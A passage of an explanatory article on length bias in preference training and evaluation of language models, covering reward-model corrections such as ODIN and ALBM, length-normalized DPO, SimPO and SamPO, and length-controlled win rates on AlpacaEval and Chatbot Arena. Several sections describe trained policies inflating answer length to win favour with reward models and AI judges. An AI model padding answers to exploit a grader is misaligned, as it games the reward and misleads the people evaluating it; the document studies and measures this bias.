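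The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads from overlapping. The length head accounts for the part of raters' preferences that length explains, so the quality head doesn't have to. Developers then drop the length head and train the policy on the quality score, r_Q, alone.

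This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At equal answer length, the resulting policies scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty, under both reinforcement-learning algorithms tested. This held even though the runs with the ordinary reward model covered a larger search over settings. Teams that later used the method as a baseline for their own methods got weaker results from it.

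**Subtracting the trend afterwards.** Developers often use reward models that someone else trained. For these, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that needs no retraining. They treat each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus for a 900-character answer, they take the average score of other answers with about 900 characters, and subtract it:

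corrected score = original score − average score of answers of similar length

A refined version replaces the plain average with locally weighted regression, which fits a line through neighbouring points and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

The team tested the correction on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average score by 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a plain penalty of 0.001 per character. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. The advantage over the plain penalty makes sense because the fitted trend is steep for a heavily biased reward model and nearly flat for an unbiased one, while the plain penalty subtracts the same amount per character for both.

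The correction assumes that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average. If the longer answers in a batch are better, the trend partly reflects that difference in quality, and subtracting the trend removes it from the scores. The corrected score also depends on the other answers in the batch, so the same answer can score higher or lower in a different batch.

Fitting a trend to existing answers can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what longer answers usually contain. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) tried to separate the two by changing one at a time. They took 50,000 pairs of answers in which the longer one was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length but made the content worse, for example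 by replacing specific information.

They used the first kind to diagnose bias. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but switches to B once A is cut to B's length with its meaning intact, then length probably decided the original preference. By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. The longer answer had won in all of these pairs, so the rate in preference data as a whole could be quite different.

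The new training data taught the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and A to a worse answer of the same length. The second preference is hard to dispute, but the first relies on which answer the model itself preferred at equal length, and no person checked whether B was better.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on human votes from Chatbot Arena in which the clearly shorter answer had won. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. On the first version of RewardBench, it rose from 49% to 51%. Guessing would score about 50% on either test, so these results show that retraining removed a strong bias toward length, but not that the model learned to recognize quality.

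The policy trained with it looks better than those figures suggest. Its answers were 45% shorter than those of a policy trained with the original reward model, and its win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 28% to 33% without any adjustment for length. Winning more often with shorter answers is good evidence that quality survived, especially with an AI judge that may favour length. This result is hard to reconcile with the reward model's near-chance performance, and the paper doesn't explain it. In the same experiment, the team's own version of ODIN also halved the length of answers but had a win rate of only 11%.

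### When the question needs a long answer

Most of these methods apply one correction to every question. Consider a penalty of 0.005 per token and two questions, with invented rewards:

| Question | Answer | Tokens | Reward | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | One sentence naming Canberra | 10 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | A paragraph that adds Sydney and the parliament | 110 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
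| How do I jump-start a car? | Connect red to red and black to black, then start both cars | 40 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| How do I jump-start a car? | The steps in order, with a warning to clip the last clamp away from the battery, where a spark could ignite gas | 140 | 1.3 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty, the longer answer scores 0.3 higher on both questions. The penalty lowers its score by 0.5 more than the shorter answer's, so the shorter answer ranks first both times. That ranking is right for the Canberra question but wrong for the car question, where the extra text prevents an injury. No other coefficient ranks both pairs correctly, because any value above 0.003 reverses both rankings and any value below it reverses neither.

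Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier fixes treat length purely as a nuisance and so also remove its legitimate influence. ODIN could in principle avoid this, because its loss depends on the correlation between quality score and length across a whole batch, so the score could still rise with length for some questions and fall for others. But when Bu and colleagues trained an ODIN reward model on WebGPT, its scores stayed nearly flat as length increased, whether raters had chosen the longer or the shorter answer.

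Their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt x:

reward = r_Q + p(x) × r_L

The prompt head's output, p(x), sets how much length should count for that question. In the example above, it could give the extra text credit for the car and none for Canberra. The team compared four reward models on WebGPT:

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer |
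|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The ordinary model misjudged most of the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Balancing and ODIN corrected many of those errors but made so many new ones on the other pairs that overall accuracy fell.

It is unclear how much of that fall is real harm. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by outcome and called those in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive", which implies that the question called for length. But that group would also include any pair in which a biased rater chose padding. A reward model with no length bias should disagree with such a rater, which lowers its measured accuracy. Still, both corrected models made more errors when the longer answer had won than when the shorter one had, which is some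 sign of overcorrection.

Comparing the trained policies doesn't depend on those labels, but it does depend on GPT-4o as the judge. The starting model averaged 198 tokens and the ordinary policy 261. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and roughly tied with the ordinary one, with 28% wins and 31% losses. The policy trained on balanced data averaged 125 tokens and lost more clearly, 25% to 45%. ALBM's policy won 37% to 28% with an average of 228 tokens, so its answers grew less than half as much as under ordinary training. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, that helped ALBM relative to ODIN, but it should have hurt ALBM against the ordinary policy, whose answers were longer.

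The gain in accuracy over an ordinary reward model is less certain. It appeared in one of two tests on other datasets and in neither of two tests with other base models. ALBM was more accurate than balancing and ODIN in all of these tests, which better supports the claim that adapting the treatment of length to the question reduces accuracy less than removing the effect of length everywhere. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found that some combinations of model and data didn't produce the problem at all.

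Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, raise a separate objection, that a plain penalty assumes each extra token raises the reward by the same amount. To measure how reward actually varies with length, they trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. In their data, the predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, rose more slowly from 100 to 200, and showed no clear trend beyond that. A penalty steep enough to cancel the length bonus on short answers would therefore also penalize tokens past 200, where there was no bonus to cancel. The local regression of Huang and colleagues can also fit a curve, but it is applied after training.

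Zhao and colleagues instead use the curve during training. They retrain the reward model to predict raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and they alternate between training the two models so that the curve is refitted as the bias changes. In their 2025 preprint, the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80% to 71% where raters had chosen the longer answer and rose from 59% to 67% where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%.

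They then had each reward model pick the best of eight sampled answers. The picks averaged 170 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 146 with the new one and 123 with ODIN. The new model's picks had the highest win rate with or without an adjustment for length, though without it they beat the ordinary model's picks by only 75.3% to 74.0%. On this evidence, ODIN shortened answers more than necessary. But the new model's fitted curve is the same for every question, so it would still treat the paragraph about Canberra and the warning about the battery alike. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the right correlation between length and human preference is exactly zero, since people sometimes ask for detail.

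## What does length normalization change in direct preference methods?

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so developers who use it have to deal with length in the loss or in the data. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

r(y) = β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r(y) is the implicit reward, π is the policy, π_ref is the frozen starting model, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty.

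### Every token adds to the total

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum:

r(y) = β × (log-ratio of token 1 + log-ratio of token 2 + … + log-ratio of the last token)

A long answer can therefore collect a large reward from small differences. Suppose the policy makes every token of two answers about 5% more probable than the starting model did, a log-ratio of 0.05 per token:

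| Answer | Sum of log-ratios | Reward from the sum (β = 0.1) | Average log-ratio | Reward from the average (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 200 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With the sum, the longer answer leads by 0.5. With the average, the two tie. (Averages are much smaller numbers than sums, so developers pair them with a larger β.)

Because the reward is a sum over tokens, small changes to each token can move a long answer's reward a lot. Training can fit a rater's preference for or against the 200-token answer by slightly raising or lowering each token's probability. In most preference data the longer answer wins more often, so training mostly raises the rewards of long answers.

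Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how much the sum matters. From UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they took 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set. Across five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, the model averaged 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second. Its score for following precise instructions was 37.9 with the first set and 6.0 with the second. When the team changed the loss to count the same number of tokens from each answer, the averages were 50.8 and 49.7. The two sets contain different pairs, but the nine-point gain on the second set came from changing the loss alone.

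### How far DPO lengthened answers

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study length bias in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH conversations and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected ones. A weaker drift penalty made the answers even longer.

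A length gap of 5% to 8% in the data thus became a doubling in length, although DPO never scores the policy's own answers during training. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, so checking it only on those would have missed the bias. On answers that the trained policy wrote, which were often longer than anything in the data, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward.

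Their remedy carries the length penalty from RLHF over to DPO. They took the objective behind DPO and subtracted α for each token of the answer, whose length is |y|. The ideal policy for this new objective is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^((r(y) − α|y|)/β)

Solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β × log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + α|y| + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss with one added term, or margin:

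loss = −log σ( β × log-ratio(y_w) − β × log-ratio(y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The plus sign reduces the influence of pairs whose preferred answer is longer, although it seems to favour them. The answer lengths in the dataset are fixed, so the policy can't change this term, which only shifts each pair's starting margin. With α = 0.01 and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair has a margin of 1 at the start of training, equivalent to a 73% chance that the preferred answer wins, and about half its usual influence. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the pair starts with a margin of −1 and has nearly 1.5 times its usual influence. The sign is easy to confuse, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports reversing the one in Park and colleagues' equation for its own tests, although the derivation gives a plus.

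With the margin, answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's. When GPT-4 compared them with the preferred answers in the datasets, the win rate rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin's advantage is clearer when policies are compared at the same average length. An ordinary DPO policy can also write short answers if the drift penalty is strong, but policies with the margin and a weaker penalty beat the datasets' answers more often. The improvement was close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

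On the conversations, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The policy trained with the margin kept improving for two full passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect the difference arises because ordinary DPO quickly learns to produce longer answers, which raises its win rate with a judge that favors them, and then fails to learn subtler features.

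The margin limits the growth but does not remove the tendency behind it. In policies trained with the margin, implicit rewards also rose with the length of the policies' own answers. The experiments covered one small model and two datasets with short answers.

### Averages instead of sums

Length normalization changes the reward itself. Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

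r(y) = (β / |y|) × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and dropped the starting model from the formula:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) × log π(y_w|x) − (β / |y_l|) × log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Meng and colleagues changed the reward to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under the policy alone, so that training would match generation, when a model uses only its own probabilities. After ordinary DPO, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. Dropping the starting model also reduced training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

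The constant γ is a target margin. The loss gives the preferred answer no better than even odds until it leads by γ, so the policy has to separate the two answers clearly. Raising γ improved win rates up to a point and then lowered them.

SimPO depends on length normalization more than DPO does. Log-probabilities are negative, so every additional token lowers the sum. If tokens average −1, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer −200. When the longer answer is the preferred one, training with a loss based on sums has to raise its tokens' probabilities a lot for that answer to score higher. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO without normalization produced long, repetitive text.

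The SimPO paper compares SimPO with DPO from four starting models. The "Base" models were fine-tuned for the paper on public chat data, and the "Instruct" models are the developers' finished chat models. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against its own, and the table gives win rates before and after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

| Model | Answer length in characters: start → DPO → SimPO | Raw win rate: DPO → SimPO | Length-controlled win rate: DPO → SimPO |
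|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 914 → 1,477 → 1,868 | 12.5% → 20.8% | 15.1% → 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,676 → 1,808 → 2,193 | 24.9% → 34.8% | 26.8% → 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1,082 → 1,585 → 1,795 | 15.5% → 20.3% | 18.2% → 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,920 → 1,883 → 1,825 | 37.9% → 40.5% | 40.3% → 44.7% |

SimPO won more often than DPO on both measures in all four comparisons, but its answers were 13% to 26% longer in three of them. Starting from Mistral 7B Base, SimPO doubled the model's original answer length. The team's strongest model, which started from Google's Gemma 2 9B, also improved while writing longer answers. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its answers grew from 1,571 characters to 1,833.

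Meng and colleagues nevertheless describe SimPO's exploitation of length as minimal, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. In their own figures for Mistral 7B Instruct, however, the length-controlled rate is lower. The test is also weak, because the adjustment raises the score of a model that writes less than the benchmark's baseline, however much its answers grew in training. Mistral 7B Base already had a higher length-controlled rate than raw rate before any preference training (8.4% against 6.2%). The results support the narrower conclusion that SimPO's gains do not come only from length.

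Length normalization in SimPO can improve a model without shortening its answers. When normalization was removed, Mistral 7B Base's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers grew from 1,868 characters to 2,345. Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate also fell, from 32.1% to 19.1%, but its answers became slightly shorter, from 2,193 characters to 2,067.

Normalization is less essential in DPO, because the starting model's probabilities already offset much of the effect of length. When Meng and colleagues added it to DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral Base and fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral Instruct. They note that preferred answers were much longer than rejected ones in the data for Base, but about equally long in the data for Instruct. If that difference explains the results, normalization helps when the data are skewed in length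 and hurts otherwise.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that length normalization significantly reduced the scores of its method, which weights some tokens more than others, on two chat benchmarks. Part of the harm may come from β, because, as the paper notes, dividing by length in effect lowers β and so loosens the drift penalty. A fair comparison has to tune β separately for each version of the loss.

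### Equal samples of tokens

Lu and colleagues kept the sum of token log-ratios but took it over the same number of tokens in both answers. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, their method, SamPO, uses a random 100 of the 200. Averaged over many random draws, this gives the average log-ratio multiplied by the shorter answer's length, so SamPO is closely related to length normalization. It differs in its scale and its randomness, and Lu and colleagues value the randomness because a plain average hides the variation among tokens.

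They also tested the other methods on UltraFeedback, with nearly the same settings for each. Lengths are in tokens, and the two percentages are the raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Method | Tülu 2 13B: length | Win rates | Llama 3 8B Instruct: length | Win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 5.1% / 10.0% | 421 | 22.6% / 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7% / 15.0% | 422 | 23.3% / 23.2% |
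| DPO with Park and colleagues' margin | 250 | 7.5% / 13.4% | 377 | 24.0% / 27.4% |
| DPO with averages, rescaled | 283 | 9.2% / 14.5% | not reported | not reported |
| SimPO | 336 | 5.2% / 7.8% | 375 | 26.8% / 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.8% / 17.6% | 375 | 29.0% / 32.0% |

On Tülu 2, DPO added 110 tokens to the average answer. The margin prevented all of that growth and averaging prevented most of it, but both lowered the win rate somewhat, even after adjusting for length. SamPO had the highest win rates but prevented less than a third of the growth. On Llama 3, DPO did not lengthen answers, but the three alternatives tested there shortened them by about a tenth and won more often.

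SimPO's poor result on Tülu 2 may be partly due to the settings used. Meng and colleagues found that all of these methods need careful tuning, but Lu and colleagues deliberately held most settings constant.

The same loss can also produce shorter answers than DPO on one dataset and longer ones on another. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH conversations, DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens, SamPO's 113 and SimPO's only 15. In one case, the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links" and the SimPO model's was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's and 83% for SamPO's. On the Reddit data, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54, and won more often, 66% against 61%.

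*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood so that the longer answer's extra length counts for less. It reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter than those of existing methods, with better performance.

### A neutral loss still learns from biased labels

Length normalization removes the advantage that longer answers get from summing over more tokens, so two answers whose tokens have gained equally in log-probability now get equal rewards. It does not change which answers the raters preferred. Suppose the data repeatedly pair "Canberra." with the paragraph about Canberra, and the raters prefer the paragraph. Training can raise the paragraph's average log-ratio by making its tokens more probable, including the padding, and can lower the short answer's average by making it less probable that an answer ends after "Canberra".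 Both changes teach the policy to keep writing, and neither depends on summing over more tokens.

Dividing by length can even strengthen what the model learns about length. Each token carries a third of the answer's weight in a three-token answer, but only a hundredth in a 100-token answer. Training therefore strongly discourages stopping early when a short answer is rejected, and strongly encourages it when a short answer is preferred. This may help explain how SimPO could double the length of answers on one dataset and cut them to 15 tokens on another.

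When the loss is averaged within each answer, each token in a long rejected answer is pushed down less than each token in a short one. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers avoided averaging within each answer during reinforcement learning for a related reason. They divided the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch to prevent length bias.

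Equal rewards also no longer mean equal changes in probability. In the example with 100 and 200 tokens, both answers have an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token, but the policy has multiplied the probability of the shorter answer by e^5, or about 150, and that of the longer one by e^10, or about 22,000. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, the normalized loss does not depend on that difference, so nothing in the loss itself limits the larger increase for the longer answer.

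*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that the choice of preference labels can affect answer length. One policy learned from pairs in which the larger model's answer was always labeled as better, and another learned from labels by a GPT-4o judge, which the researchers took from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models after pretraining. The second policy's answers on AlpacaEval were about 200 characters longer. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for longer answers, which is the most likely explanation, though they did not isolate its effect.

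### Training a model to obey a length limit

All of these methods are meant to produce answers of the right length when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead trains the policy to respect a limit stated in the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 80 words or less."

The method makes new preference pairs from old ones. If the preferred answer has 200 words and the rejected one has 100, one copy of the pair gets a length limit that both answers meet, so the preference stays the same. The other copy gets a limit between 100 and 200 words, so the longer answer exceeds it and the shorter one becomes the preferred answer. If the shorter answer was already preferred, it stays preferred in both copies. The researchers made 5,954 such pairs from 3,200 human-written examples and trained on the old and new pairs together, using the ordinary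 DPO loss.

For the test, they set each limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer that exceeded the limit lost automatically. They also ran AlpacaEval without any limits:

| Model | Answers over the limit: DPO → new method | Words when no limit is given: DPO → new method | Raw win rate, no limit | Length-controlled win rate, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 211 → 220 | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% |
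| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 218 → 242 | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 188 → 158 | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 308 → 285 | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% |

The trained models stayed within length limits far more often, even when the limits were much tighter. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth of its original value, the version of Llama 2 70B Base trained with ordinary DPO exceeded nearly all of them, while the new version exceeded fewer than 10%. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 49% of the original limits.

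Park and colleagues' margin was a poor substitute for the new method because it shortened answers in general without training the model to follow a length limit. At its stronger setting, it cut Llama 2 70B Base's average answer under a limit from 216 words to 178, but 45% of answers were still too long. The new method averaged 151 words and raised the win rate under limits from 4.6% to 13.6%.

Without a length limit, answers became longer for two models and shorter for the other two. The method mainly gives control to users who ask for a particular length.

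### What open recipes adopted

Length-normalized DPO has become a common choice in open post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), which combines the strengths of several models in one, adopted it after a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. The average benchmark score was 47.3 with normalization, 46.2 with ordinary DPO and 42.6 before training. Most of the gain was in mathematics and coding. The developers say normalization reduced needless verbosity, but a benchmark average can't confirm that.

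*Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model released in November, uses the same loss with β = 5. It argues from the arithmetic of the sum that division by length "removes this bias". That is correct for the part of the bias that comes from counting tokens. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses normalized DPO with β = 5 to train OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3's predecessor, on that model's official preference data. The paper's standard DPO setting keeps the sum. It discards pairs in which either text, including the prompt, reaches 2,048 tokens. This keeps training manageable but does not balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

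*Olmo 3* describes altering preference data to reduce length bias for its Instruct models, which answer everyday requests without a long chain of reasoning. The developers observed that the usual ways of building such data "often promote overly verbose responses". For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, they describe filtering the preferred answers by topic and for text in which a model identifies itself as another developer's. They left the rejected answers unfiltered and mention no filter for length.

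The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 42.2% to 69.7% during preference training, then fell to 59.8% after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the developers tried rewarding models for meeting a length target, but dropped this because it did not improve performance on other tasks.

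## What do length-controlled evaluations measure?

The Olmo 3 developers report a length-controlled win rate of 69.7% on AlpacaEval, an estimate from a regression on the judge's verdicts. Chatbot Arena now ranks text models with a similar adjustment to people's votes. Both adjustments change the models' scores without changing their answers.

### A win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its 805 instructions resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's web demo. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and judges them against the evaluated model's answers. For each instruction, it outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data showed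 a similar preference for longer answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, this became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

Their adjustment starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

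The first term is the difference in overall strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the length term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh flattens out for large values, the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ values set how much that difficulty affects each model. For example, a baseline that is good at coding is harder to beat on coding questions.

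To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over all the instructions. The table works through single comparisons with φ = 1 and the instruction term left out:

| Comparison | θ_m − θ_b | Length difference (standard deviations) | Raw chance of winning | Controlled chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, equal lengths | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
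| Equal models, longer answer | 0 | +1 | 68% | 50% |
| Equal models, much longer answer | 0 | +3 | 73% | 50% |
| Better model, shorter answer | 0.5 | −1 | 43% | 62% |

When two equally strong models differ in answer length by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins 68% of the time, and the adjustment brings this back to 50%. In the last row, the better model loses more often than it wins because its answers are shorter, and the adjustment puts it ahead.

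The team estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fits the other values for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves earlier scores unchanged. Fitting separately also gives each model its own φ, which depends on how its results vary with length across instructions.

The result still has the basic properties of a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%. The method also takes little computation because it reuses the judge's existing verdicts, while AdapAlpaca, the length-matched version of the benchmark, needs several sets of baseline answers and new comparisons.

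### How much of the length effect it removes

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by running six models with three prompts. One was the ordinary prompt, another asked for as much detail as possible, and the third asked for concise answers that still gave all the necessary information. The table shows the win rates of five of the models in percent:

| Model | Concise prompt: raw → controlled | Ordinary prompt: raw → controlled | Detailed prompt: raw → controlled |
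|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt moved Claude 2.1's unadjusted win rate from level with the older GPT-4's to nearly nine points above it. After the length adjustment, the same sentence only brought Claude 2.1 level with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Across the models, the adjustment reduced the normalized standard deviation of the win rate over the three prompts from 25% to 10%.

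GPT-4 Turbo is the most informative case because its own ordinary answers are the baseline, so at equal length it should score about 50% whichever prompt it received. The request for detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points, and the adjustment removed all but 1.6 of them. The request for brevity lowered the raw win rate by 27.1 points, and the adjustment restored 19 of them. Part of the remaining eight-point loss may reflect worse answers, if the model left out things that readers needed.

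Mixtral's results provide another check on the regression. Based on Mixtral's ordinary answers, the regression estimated that it would win 23.7% of comparisons at the baseline's length. When asked for detail, Mixtral won 24.6%. The adjustment lowered that figure slightly, so those answers were probably a little longer than the baseline's, and the estimate was about right. The older GPT-4's estimate of 30.2% can't be checked this way. Even its detailed answers won only 23.2%, and the adjustment raised that score by more than ten points, which suggests that they were much shorter than the baseline's. The 30.2% is therefore a prediction about longer answers than this model wrote under any of the three prompts.

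The adjustment also reordered the leaderboard. Snorkel's fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from second place to tenth. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with answers about half as long, rose from seventh to second. Proprietary models generally gained, and the models that lost the most were open ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues call this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. The pattern doesn't establish that anyone did so deliberately, because a team that trains on an AI judge's preferences can get longer answers without intending to.

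As a final test, they compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. With length control, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Both figures are high, and with only 38 models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the models, so a high one doesn't show that any particular win rate is right.

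The adjusted AI judge agreed better with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but the Arena did not yet correct those votes for length, and they may themselves have favoured longer answers. The adjustment may have improved agreement because GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than Arena's voters did, or because developers had tuned their models to AlpacaEval and not to the Arena. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and concede that its voters may focus on surface features. Agreement with the votes is enough for a developer who wants a cheap forecast of Arena rank, but finding out which model is better apart from length requires correcting the votes as well.

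### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Anthropic's much-praised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argued that Arena rank was most strongly related to a certain writing style and a willingness to do what users asked, and that people were wrong to read it as a ranking of ability on hard tasks. That August, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, published an analysis of how much style affected the rankings.

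The Arena ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one score for each model's strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added a term to the formula for each of four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

P(A beats B) = logistic( strength_A − strength_B + γ_1 × z_1 + … + γ_4 × z_4 )

z = normalized value of (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

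Dividing the length difference by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token gap is 2% of the combined length for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this regression gives length the same coefficient for every model.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text, so length mattered at least eight times as much as any formatting feature. If normalizing means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has a 56% chance of winning when the models are equally strong. That small advantage in a single vote corresponds to about 43 points on the Arena's scale. In October 2026, only ten points separated the two highest entries in LLM Reference's *chatbot arena*, which tracks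 the site's scores.

Controlling for style changed many ranks, though ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The shifts were similar on harder prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to 11th.

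The formatting coefficients in LMSYS's regression are small only when length is also included. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the number of lists partly stood in for length. This helps explain why Claude 3 Opus rose much further when LMSYS controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length. Length can likewise stand in for anything correlated with it that the regression omits, such as the quality of the answer.

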